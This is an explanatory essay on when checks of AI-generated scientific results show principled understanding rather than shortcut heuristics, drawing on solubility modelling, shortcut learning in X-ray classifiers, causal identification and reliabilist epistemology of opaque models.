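# When checks on AI-generated scientific results show understanding rather than heuristics

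## Three questions about a result from an AI system

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to predict the properties of molecules and materials, find formulas that fit data, propose causes and prove theorems. Other people decide how far to trust the results through validation, which here means any check against something other than the system's own assurance, such as a laboratory measurement or a formal proof. A system can pass such a check by applying a general principle that covers the case, or by applying a rule of thumb that happens to work on the cases people tested. The two can look the same during the test, but the difference appears later, when someone uses the system on something new.

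In an invented example, a drug company has a model that predicts which compounds dissolve in water. The company's chemists trained it on several thousand compounds they had measured and tested it on another 200 they had held out at random. It predicted 190 of those correctly. The software also prints the explanation that a compound dissolves when water attracts its molecules strongly enough to pull them out of their crystal. The chemists are now starting work on a new class of compounds, whose molecules are flat and rigid, unlike those in the training data, and they ask whether they can trust the model for these.

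Models of this kind exist. In *Machine learning with physicochemical relationships*, Boobier, Hose and colleagues (2020) built solubility models on a small set of quantities chosen from the physics of dissolving, and the models' errors came close to the noise the researchers expected in the training data. In *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025) reported models that predict solubility for unfamiliar compounds two to three times more accurately than the best earlier one. The measurements used to test these models are themselves fairly rough. The researchers estimated their noise at 0.5 to 1 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, a factor of roughly three to ten in solubility.

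### Result, mechanism and process

The chemists' question breaks down into three.

- Is the result true? That is, do the compounds that the model marks as soluble dissolve?
- Is the stated mechanism true? That is, does the contest between water and crystal really decide what dissolves?
- Did the system reach the result by that mechanism? That is, does the model's computation weigh water against crystal, or does it do something else that ends in the same answer?

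The result is the claim the system delivers, and the stated mechanism is the explanation given for why that claim is true. The process is the computation or reasoning that actually produced the result. A finding about the mechanism doesn't settle questions about the process, or vice versa, because the mechanism concerns molecules and the process concerns a program.

Suppose the model only counts atoms, and marks a compound as soluble whenever its molecule has at least one oxygen or nitrogen atom for every three carbons. This rule is nearly always right for the company's existing compounds, because oxygen and nitrogen attract water and the compounds are otherwise much alike. The predictions are true and the printed explanation is decent chemistry, but somebody took that explanation from a textbook, and it does not describe how the model got its answers.

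Now suppose the software prints a different explanation, that compounds dissolve because they have enough oxygen and nitrogen relative to their carbon. This describes exactly how the model makes its predictions, which are as good as before. But it is a false account of why compounds dissolve, because it ignores how strongly the molecules hold together in the crystal. Uric acid has seven oxygen and nitrogen atoms to five carbons, yet it barely dissolves in water because its flat molecules pack tightly and attract one another strongly.

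The last variation replaces the atom counter with a model that does estimate both pulls, and restores the original explanation. The explanation is true and the process follows it, but a prediction can still be wrong, for example if someone enters the wrong melting point and the program underestimates the strength of the crystal. Together, the variations show that a yes to any one of the three questions does not guarantee a yes to either of the others. The mechanism is therefore neither established by a correct prediction nor refuted by a wrong one.

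Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, but this explanation may not match the process that produced the answer, so it needs checking too. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that such text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model. The essay also describes an experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. The researchers interviewed for the essay accept that such findings may not apply to the newest commercial models.

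### Heuristics, principles and mixtures of the two

The atom count is a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers in a limited range of cases without representing what makes them right. Principled understanding relies on one general principle that also covers new cases and shows where a claim stops holding. The explanation in terms of water and crystal meets both conditions, because it applies to uric acid as well as sugar and shows that the atom count is unreliable for compounds with unusually strong crystals.

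*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues against treating a model's understanding as a yes-or-no question. It describes understanding as grasping connections and sorts findings about the insides of language models into a hierarchy. The lowest level is conceptual understanding, where one internal representation covers many appearances of the same thing. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet has a pattern of activity that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The next level is state-of-the-world understanding, where a model connects such representations into facts and can keep track as the facts change. The paper's example is a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity,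 and when they altered that activity to change the position, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Principled understanding is the highest level, and Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on other sums. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Inspection showed that the network had learned to represent each number as an angle and add by rotation, so that 55 + 71 goes once round the circle and lands on 13. That procedure works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training set.

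Large models are much less tidy inside. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of memorised answers, shallow rules and general procedures, all running at once. Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digit. Near the end of a game, the Othello model appears to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough. In tests of logical inference, researchers found a part of the network that handles logical form correctly. Other parts that respond to content can outweigh it, which makes the model less likely to accept a valid argument with silly premises.

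So the system may have reached the result by that mechanism only partly, or only in some cases. Success on many cases does not show which is true, because two models can compute the same outputs through different internal structure, as *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues.

Modular addition is also an easy case because the relevant facts can be proved. Beckmann and Queloz credit the network for using a procedure that rests on true geometric facts, and mathematics lets us prove that they are true. We can't prove a mechanism for solubility in the same way. The atom count is compact and unifies thousands of cases, but it doesn't correctly explain why compounds dissolve. The truth of a mechanism therefore has to be checked separately from how well the process unifies its cases.

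### Clever Hans and shortcut learning

Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Berlin in the early twentieth century, is a well-known case of a heuristic mistaken for understanding. He appeared to do arithmetic, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a review of the machine-learning literature, recounts that he relied on the questioner's subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. Hiding the face is an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one factor, with the others held fixed, to see what depends on it. Giving Hans more sums with the questioner in plain view would not have exposed the heuristic.

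Machine-learning researchers have borrowed his name for programs that do the same, though the more formal term is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had been using position and ignoring shape.

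Trying the network on new pictures with the old layout is a held-out test, meaning a test on data kept out of training but usually drawn from the same source. Such a test catches a program that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that uses a shortcut that works throughout the source. The drug company's 190 out of 200 has this weakness because the chemists picked those 200 at random from the same collection. Geirhos and colleagues cite a medical case with the same problem, in which a program detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

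Something similar may be happening in chemistry. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, used ChEMBL, a public database of measurements of how compounds act on biological targets. They trained a program to guess, from a molecule's structure, which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. One of its top five guesses was right 60 per cent of the time. They then gave a second program only those guesses and the name of the target protein, and had it predict whether the compound would be active. It scored 0.652, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A comparable program with access to the structure scored 0.656. Laboratories have favourite targets and kinds of molecule, so knowing who made a compound helps predict what it does.

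Blevins and Quigley examine a limitation of their own experiment. The guesses about authorship come from the structure, and much of the structure can be recovered from the guesses. The experiment shows that a model can earn this rather modest score by using guesses about authorship, but not that ordinary models do so.

In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) ran the same sort of audit on five prediction tasks in materials science, using guesses about author, journal and year of publication. A model using these guesses identified the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar cells with an accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.899 for a model using the material's composition. The tie is less striking than it looks, because a program that always predicts "no" would also score about 0.90 when only one cell in ten is a "yes". Jablonka cautions that the size of the effect depends on the measure. For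 battery capacity, the bibliographic guesses did no better than predicting the average every time. Shortcuts of this kind therefore vary by dataset, and researchers have to check each dataset for them.

### Where a heuristic fails

Many of the flat, rigid compounds are rich in nitrogen, so the atom counter will mark them as soluble with the same apparent confidence as before. It will often be wrong, because an atom count stays the same however strong the crystal becomes. The practical problem with heuristics is that their output doesn't show where they will fail. A model that estimates the strength of the crystal would at least return an unusual number, which a chemist could notice before spending a month on synthesis.

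The old compounds and the new ones belong to different regimes. A regime is a range of conditions, such as distances, temperatures or here types of molecule, over which someone claims that a result holds. Accuracy usually falls when a model moves from one regime to another. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, covered more than 150 combinations of model and task, and even the best model's average error was three times as high on molecules outside the range of its training data. The chemists therefore cannot assume that their 95 per cent holds for the new class. A larger error there would not prove that the model uses a heuristic, however, because a model with the right principle but poor estimates of the quantities in it would also lose accuracy.

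Chemical regulators have long dealt with this. The *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), agreed by the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cover models that predict a chemical's effects or properties from its structure. They call for a "defined domain of applicability", which is another term for a regime, and separately for measures of predictive performance and "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible". The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions, so assessors should also check individual predictions, including whether the substance falls inside the domain. Such a boundary is a warning that people attach to a model from outside, and it is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The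 framework's expert group left out how to measure performance on outside data because there was no scientific consensus.

Heuristics can still be legitimate. According to a note accompanying the OECD principles, a model without a mechanistic interpretation may still be useful to regulators. Some researchers would go further and judge AI systems mainly by what they can do. Jablonka, however, told Science News (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*) that one typically cannot trust a scientific result without trusting the process behind it. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that human scientists use rules of thumb all the time, but think people have the advantage of being able to override a shortcut and look for a more economical explanation.

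Chemistry students learn that "like dissolves like", meaning that substances whose molecules carry uneven electric charge tend to dissolve in water, and oils tend to dissolve in other oils. Uric acid breaks this rule too. Chemists still use the rule to choose solvents, and reasonably so, because they know roughly where it fails. If the drug company only wants to rank its next fifty compounds of the familiar kind, the atom counter will probably be good enough. But success on those compounds would not justify relying on it for the flat molecules, or claiming that the model has found out why compounds dissolve.

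## Why matching outcomes do not reveal a mechanism

The drug company's chemists could respond by improving the model until nearly every prediction was right, and by replacing the textbook explanation with one that correctly describes the model's computation. Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a correct description of the model would not necessarily be a correct description of solubility, even if the model were always right.

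### Reliability and faithfulness

A model is reliable when its outputs match real-world outcomes at a known, sufficient rate. An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not the world works that way. Oh and Jin write *f* for the phenomenon (here, the true relationship between a compound and its solubility), *h* for the model, and *g* for an explanation extracted from *h*. Chemists check reliability by comparing the predictions of *h* with their measurements, and faithfulness by comparing *g* with *h*.

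The chemists want to know the structure of *f*, meaning its causal or mechanistic organisation. A measured solubility is an outcome of that structure, and many structures could produce the same outcome. Better measurements improve the comparison between predictions and outcomes, and better tools for looking inside the model improve the comparison between explanation and program, but nobody has yet compared the program with the crystal. Oh and Jin apply this argument even to circuit-level explanations, which trace the individual steps of a network's computation. These give more detail than a list of important inputs, but only about the network.

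Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases, in which the model agrees with the world over a wider and wider range.

### A shortcut that fails at a new hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated how, by training similar networks on similar data. The 112,120 negative images came from one US hospital, and the 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources. Anything that distinguished the two collections therefore also distinguished the positive images from the negative ones.

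On held-out images from the same collections, the networks scored 0.992, on a scale where 0.5 is again chance. They scored 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, where they expected fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. These networks did no better, scoring 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the original collections.

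The drop might also have occurred because many of the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory but had no visible signs of disease in their lungs. To check, the researchers relabelled the images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. Simpler networks had the same gap.

The researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted the laterality marker, a small letter or token that shows which side of the patient is which. The marker's style differed between the two collections. To test whether the networks used the marker, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about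 one in a million to roughly even. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect on that image. This test used a single pair of images, but it shows that a network's prediction can depend heavily on the marker.

The swap confirmed that the saliency maps were faithful here. But a map highlights lungs and markers in the same colours. Oh and Jin point out that the researchers could treat the lungs as a sign of disease and the marker as incidental only because they knew what radiologists examine and where the images came from.

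### A shortcut that works in every available population

Another shortcut, harder to catch, was the position of the shoulders, which tended to appear at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold. The Spanish images had the same difference in positioning, so a network that used it could have kept that part of its score in Spain. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They did not measure that share directly, but they give good reason to doubt that the 0.76 came entirely from such signs.

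Oh and Jin consider the extreme version of this possibility. Suppose that positioning goes with disease in every population anyone can test, and that one model uses signs of disease while another uses positioning. The two features agree in every available patient, so the models make identical predictions, and no analysis of their test records can tell them apart. Testing on another population doesn't help. If the features agree there too, the researchers learn nothing new, and if they disagree, the positioning model fails and the problem is the easier one from the previous section.

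An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the model relies on signs of disease or on the patient's position. By assumption, no collection of X-rays, however large, contains such a case, so researchers would have to create or seek out one. They could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position, or find a ward where staff X-ray everyone in the same position. Both approaches require prior knowledge of the disease or the hospital, which neither the model's test scores nor a faithful explanation of the model would provide.

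Real positioning is only a possible example, because DeGrave and colleagues compared just two datasets, which don't cover all hospitals. The argument doesn't depend on this example.

### A perfect predictor with the wrong structure

The last case involves no shortcut. Suppose a wheel with 113 notches starts at notch 0, and someone turns it by 55 notches and then by 71. A network like Nanda's, which adds by rotation, correctly predicts that the wheel ends up at notch 13. A program that adds the two numbers by ordinary arithmetic and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more makes the same prediction, and both methods are right for every pair of numbers.

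A faithful explanation of the network describes a rotation, which is also what happens in the box, while a faithful explanation of the program describes carrying and subtracting, which the wheel does not do. A scientist who cannot see into the box, and knows only that her model is always right and her explanation of it is faithful, cannot tell whether that explanation also describes the box. If somebody replaced the wheel with an electronic counter that subtracts 113, every test score would stay the same, but the program's explanation would now be the one that describes the box.

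If the scientist happens to have the network, she will correctly believe that something in the box rotates. Oh and Jin deny that she knows it, because a colleague with the other program would have equally good evidence for a false belief. She could find out whether anything rotates by opening the box or jamming the mechanism halfway through a turn. Researchers can also compare structures directly when they already know the true law, as in experiments on models of planetary motion.

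Allowing only models with the right causal structure only partly solves this problem. A medical team could build a network that has to assess the lungs first and base its diagnosis on that assessment alone. A faithful explanation of this network would describe the disease correctly in outline. Oh and Jin accept this, but they point out that the doctors who designed the network supplied the outline, so nobody discovered it by using the model. The network can also still assess the lungs in any way that fits the data, so the same problem returns at that finer level.

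They agree that a good track record is enough for someone who only wants predictions. They also think an explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, provided the explanation fits existing theory or can be tested empirically. But they deny that the track record and the explanation establish how the phenomenon actually works.

The argument doesn't indicate how many rival structures would survive in practice, and I'd expect that number to matter a great deal.

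If a model had to predict a compound's melting point as well as its solubility, for example, it would be much less able to succeed by counting atoms.

### Which questions the data can settle

*Position* (McCormick, 2026) classifies questions about a mechanism by how far the evidence narrows their answers. A question, such as what would happen under an intervention, is identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. It is partially identified if the answers differ but stay within a limited range. Identification depends on the question, so the same data can determine the answer to one question while placing little or no limit on the answer to another.

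McCormick's main example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas. Mendel crossed peas that had round yellow seeds with peas that had wrinkled green ones, then crossed the hybrid offspring with each other. In the next generation, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds occur in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this by proposing that each parent passes on one of its two hereditary factors for each trait, and that round and yellow are dominant. McCormick compares this with a deliberately crude rival, in which tosses of two weighted coins determine the shape and colour of each seed, and each coin gives the dominant form three times in four. The chance of a round yellow seed is then 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, and the other proportions match as well, so counting more seeds of this generation cannot distinguish the two theories.

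Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes Mendel's theory from the coins, because the theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins still predict 9:3:3:1. McCormick also trained 60 small neural networks on simulated peas from the original generation and tested them on this new cross. Even networks with nearly the same test scores made noticeably different predictions. The disagreement among such networks fell by about two-thirds, from 0.095 to 0.029 on McCormick's measure, when the training data included other crosses and labels for each type. That drop is unsurprising, because the added data included the cross being tested. The initial disagreement is the more useful finding, because there was no reason to expect it from the test scores.

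An intervention can also fail to separate two theories. In the nineteenth century, many people believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells did predict disease, and cleaning up sewage often improved health, as the theory implied. But cleaning up sewage also removes germs, so the improvement was equally good evidence for the germ theory. McCormick notes that researchers could tell which theory was right only when they found evidence that separated the two, for example by comparing people with different water sources and by growing the microbes in a laboratory.

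If two mechanisms produce data that look the same but give different answers to a question, any method that always returns a single answer will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. This is because how often the method gives each answer doesn't depend on which mechanism is true, and it can't give both answers more than half the time. McCormick worries about language models in particular because they readily turn an open question into a single fluent explanation, and he proposes reporting rules to prevent this.

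Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved more generally, in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, that for any system of causes in their framework, another system produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about interventions. One of their examples involves a drug that some patients choose to take. The table divides the patients into four equal groups and compares a drug that does nothing with one that would help the last group.

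| Takes the drug? | Recovers? | Recovers if given a useless drug? | Recovers if given the helpful drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns contain everything an observer would see, and they are the same for both drugs. Half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't, so both drugs look useless. But giving the helpful drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from a half to three-quarters. The observer misses this because the patients who would benefit are the ones who don't take it.

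A randomised trial would reveal the difference, but it would still leave some questions open. Bareinboim and colleagues describe another drug that saves half the patients and kills the other half, all of whom would have lived without it. In a trial, the recovery rate would be the same with and without the drug, as if it did nothing. The recovery rates therefore cannot show whether a patient who took the drug and died would otherwise have lived.

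The theorem still allows researchers to learn about causes from observation. If they had good reason to think that patients' choices were unrelated to how they would respond to the drug, they could estimate its average effect from the observed comparison. But that is an assumption about the world, which they would have to defend separately. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise start from the premise that causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations.

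### How much a passed test is worth

The chemists may be content with less than proof. They might only want to know how much more likely it is, after a successful test, that their model uses the principle about water and crystals and not the atom count. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance that the principle passes ÷ chance that the heuristic passes)

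Suppose the chemists start with even odds that the model uses the principle rather than counting atoms. A model that uses the principle would pass their held-out test with a probability of 0.95, and an atom counter would pass with a probability of 0.90. If the model passes, the odds change by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the chemists' confidence that it uses the principle from 0.50 to 0.51. Passing the test gives them good evidence that the model works on familiar compounds, but almost none about how it works.

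The chemists could instead hold the atom count fixed and vary the crystal. Maleic acid and fumaric acid contain exactly the same atoms in different arrangements, but fumaric acid forms a much stronger crystal and is roughly a hundred times less soluble in water. An atom counter has to give the same answer for both. If the chemists tested the model on a set of such pairs, it might have a probability of only 0.10 of passing by counting atoms, but still 0.95 by using the principle. Passing would then multiply the odds that it uses the principle by 9.5 and raise confidence in that explanation to 0.90. Failing would lower that confidence to about 0.05, whereas failing the held-out test would lower it only to 0.33.

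These numbers are invented, and the 0.90 depends on the starting odds. A chemist who initially gave the principle one chance in ten would reach only 0.51 after the same success. The calculation also assumes that the atom count is the only alternative to the principle. A slightly better heuristic that counted atoms and subtracted something for flat molecules might also pass many of these tests. To choose a good intervention, the chemists need some idea of which heuristics the model might be using.

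Repeating a weak test on new samples from the same collection adds little evidence for the principle. If each held-out test were independent of the others, 42 successes in a row would raise confidence in the principle to about 0.90. But these successes are not independent evidence, because the atom count works throughout the company's collection, including the next 200 compounds. After one success, another is nearly certain under either explanation, so the odds barely change. More samples do give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on that collection, which is useful for other purposes.

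The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test supports the same conclusion without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. She argues that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. The held-out test is not a severe test of the principle, because a model that merely counted atoms would probably have passed it. It can still be a severe test of the weaker claim that the model predicts familiar compounds well.

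### Lookup tables and compression

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length by searching a list, which its programmers have filled with every sensible conversation of that length. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own. Whether a system is intelligent therefore depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

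The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible sequences of twenty words, about as many as atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but the number of sensible ones also grows very quickly with length. A real system of limited size that can handle any conversation must therefore work out its replies by some more compact method. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this argument in 2007 to defend conversation as a test of intelligence. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing about what intelligence is.

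The need for compression rules out pure memorisation, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10^60, and no model can store a separate answer for each. A model that does well on molecules drawn from all over that range must therefore be using some regularity. But the atom count is also a regularity, and two lines of code can use it to give an answer for every molecule.

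Matching outcomes do not rule out memorisation if the test covers only a small part of the range of possible inputs. The 113 numbers in Nanda's experiment form 12,769 pairs, which would fit easily in a table, so correct answers alone could not have shown that the network had a general method.

McCormick accepts that scientists often make progress by assuming that the simplest rule compatible with the data is probably the true one, but he says they should state and test that assumption. On the company's original compounds, choosing the simplest rule would favour the atom count.

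### Does the argument prove too much?

Scientists never have enough data to rule out every conceivable rival to a theory. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it affects genetics and geology as much as AI. The objection is that if underdetermination prevents anyone from learning a mechanism from a model, it should also prevent anyone from knowing that germs cause cholera, and since people do know that, the argument must be flawed.

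Oh and Jin do not demand that every conceivable rival hypothesis be ruled out, so this objection, though good against anyone who does, does not apply to them. They criticise an inference from two particular kinds of evidence, accurate prediction and a faithful explanation of the predictor. The case for germs rested on other evidence, including comparisons of water supplies and experiments with cultured microbes. A doctor in 1850 with only the first two kinds might well have had a predictor of epidemics that worked by detecting bad smells.

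McCormick also accepts that useful science often relies on partial evidence, which can rule out some candidates or justify acting under uncertainty. He asks for identification, or an account of what remains open, only when someone claims to have discovered a general mechanism. The same rule would apply to a human scientist.

Someone with a large neural network faces a harder version of Mendel's problem. Mendel compared a few kinds of seed and could breed the plants that would separate one theory from another. A network may have thousands of input variables, taken from data collected for another purpose. McCormick argues that such data cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so many rules can give the same results on those combinations and different results elsewhere. Usually nobody has listed those rules, let alone designed an experiment to separate them.

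The objection has some force against the perfect predictor. If two mechanisms gave the same result for every possible observation and intervention, scientists would lose little by ignoring the difference. Few real disputes are like that. Someone can tell the wheel from the electronic counter by opening the box, and a chemist can compare maleic acid with fumaric acid in an afternoon.

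## Whether a reliable method needs to be understood

The drug company's chemists may not want to know why compounds dissolve. If they only want correct predictions, they can reasonably ask why anybody needs to understand the model. Process reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, supports them. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. One of Goldman's illustrations is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one is likely to be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

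"Understanding" here could mean that the chemists understand the model's computation, that they understand dissolving, or that the model itself has a principled understanding of dissolving. One can be present without the others. For example, Nanda's network had a general method for modular addition before anyone looked inside and recognised it, while the atom counter has no general method, however much chemistry its users know. Reliabilists deny only that scientists have to understand the computation. The best-developed version of reliabilism suggests that they still have to understand the subject.

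### Grounds for trusting an opaque process

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. Most large simulations are opaque to everyone because they have too many steps to check. Durán and Formanek hold that scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results, provided it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

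Goldman's theory requires the process to be reliable but doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek add that a scientist who calls a simulation reliable should have reasons for saying so, and they accept four kinds of reason.

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation, in their narrower sense of the word, compares its results with measurements.
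- **Robustness.** If models with different structures all give the same result, it probably doesn't come from a quirk of one of them.
- **History.** Programmers know which techniques have worked in the past and which have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls within a believable range.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second had 5 to 10 per cent more people falling ill, which the researchers attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly. But such agreement supports a result only to the extent that the models differ. If the chemists trained five networks of different designs on the company's collection, all five might end up counting atoms.

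Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak ground on its own, though they think it matters more than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. They don't offer a way to measure how much each ground contributes. They also require the grounds to be reliable, and admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning, and its main example of a system that nobody should believe is highly accurate. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate convicted or wanted criminals from people with no convictions. Its accuracy was about 95 per cent. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the photographs contained some pattern that went with the original labels. Durán denies that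 this justifies believing that anyone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used nothing that psychologists or sociologists have learned about crime.

For Durán, reliability is a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, and past success is only one sign of it. He also looks at how far established concepts and theories went into building the system, and at how its results fare when other scientists debate and test them. He applies these criteria to BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It searched a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, so its proposal already drew on some medical knowledge. Other researchers then objected that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity,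 and the team that made the proposal largely accepted the concern. Durán also imagines a version of the system that finds the same drug by data analysis alone. He would not believe its proposal until clinical trials and existing knowledge of the disease supported it.

Under Durán's reliabilism, scientists need to understand a good deal about the subject and the method's history, but they don't need to understand the computation. Scorzato (2024) disagrees about the computation. He argues that statistical analysis alone cannot show that a model is reliable, and that a model has to be interpretable before anyone can assess its reliability. Durán accepts the first claim but rejects the second, partly because he thinks it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it.

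That is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to prove an output true by looking inside the network, but looking inside can also show that something is wrong. For example, saliency maps of chest X-rays gave DeGrave and colleagues a reason to distrust networks with nearly perfect scores. So inspection provides useful evidence about reliability even if, as Durán thinks, it is not required.

### Models that only suggest what to test

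In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) defends opaque models on different grounds. He uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that an idea is right. He argues that a network's opacity does no harm if the network only helps with discovery.

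One of his two cases comes from mathematics. A knot, to a mathematician, is a closed loop in space. Some of its properties are geometric, such as the volume of the space around it, and others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds were related but didn't know how. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. That made it worth looking for a relationship. They then measured how strongly the predictions depended on each input, and three quantities stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They constructed knots that broke the first guess, revised it, and proved this theorem for a large class called hyperbolic knots:

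|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature of the knot K, vol is its volume, inj is another geometric measure called the injectivity radius, and c is the same constant for every such knot. The knot's geometry therefore limits how much twice the signature can differ from the slope. The proof does not use the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network had relied on some accidental feature of its training data.

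The other case is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. The best theory scored 0.583, where 0.5 is chance, and a network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures related to stress in the ground explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was an input or output of the network, and nobody knows whether the network represents them. Duede argues that this doesn't matter, because geophysicists can judge a revised theory by how well it fits physical principles and by its own predictions.

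The drug company could use its model in the same way by making and measuring every compound it recommends. A wrong recommendation would waste some work but wouldn't leave anyone with a false belief about that compound. However, nobody would measure the compounds the model rejects. If it wrongly rejected a whole class of soluble molecules, the company wouldn't discover the mistake unless its chemists also made and measured a few of the rejected compounds.

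Duede is much stricter about outputs that scientists treat as findings in their own right, such as predicted protein structures. For these, he thinks scientists generally need to know the network's logic, because nobody has yet established another form of justification that goes beyond accuracy on held-out data. Durán tries to supply one with his three kinds of evidence.

### What a track record leaves out

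Suppose the atom counter is right for 95 per cent of familiar compounds and 40 per cent of flat ones. In a year when half of the company's compounds are flat, it will be right 67.5 per cent of the time. Each percentage is correct for its own set of compounds, so the model has no single reliability rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A track record gives a success rate for a particular mix of cases, and someone still has to decide whether the next case belongs to that mix.

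Acting on a prediction can also change the conditions that made it accurate. Durán describes a network that predicted low risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This was statistically correct, but doctors were already treating asthmatic patients differently. If a hospital sent these patients home because of their low scores, they would lose the care that may have kept their risk low.

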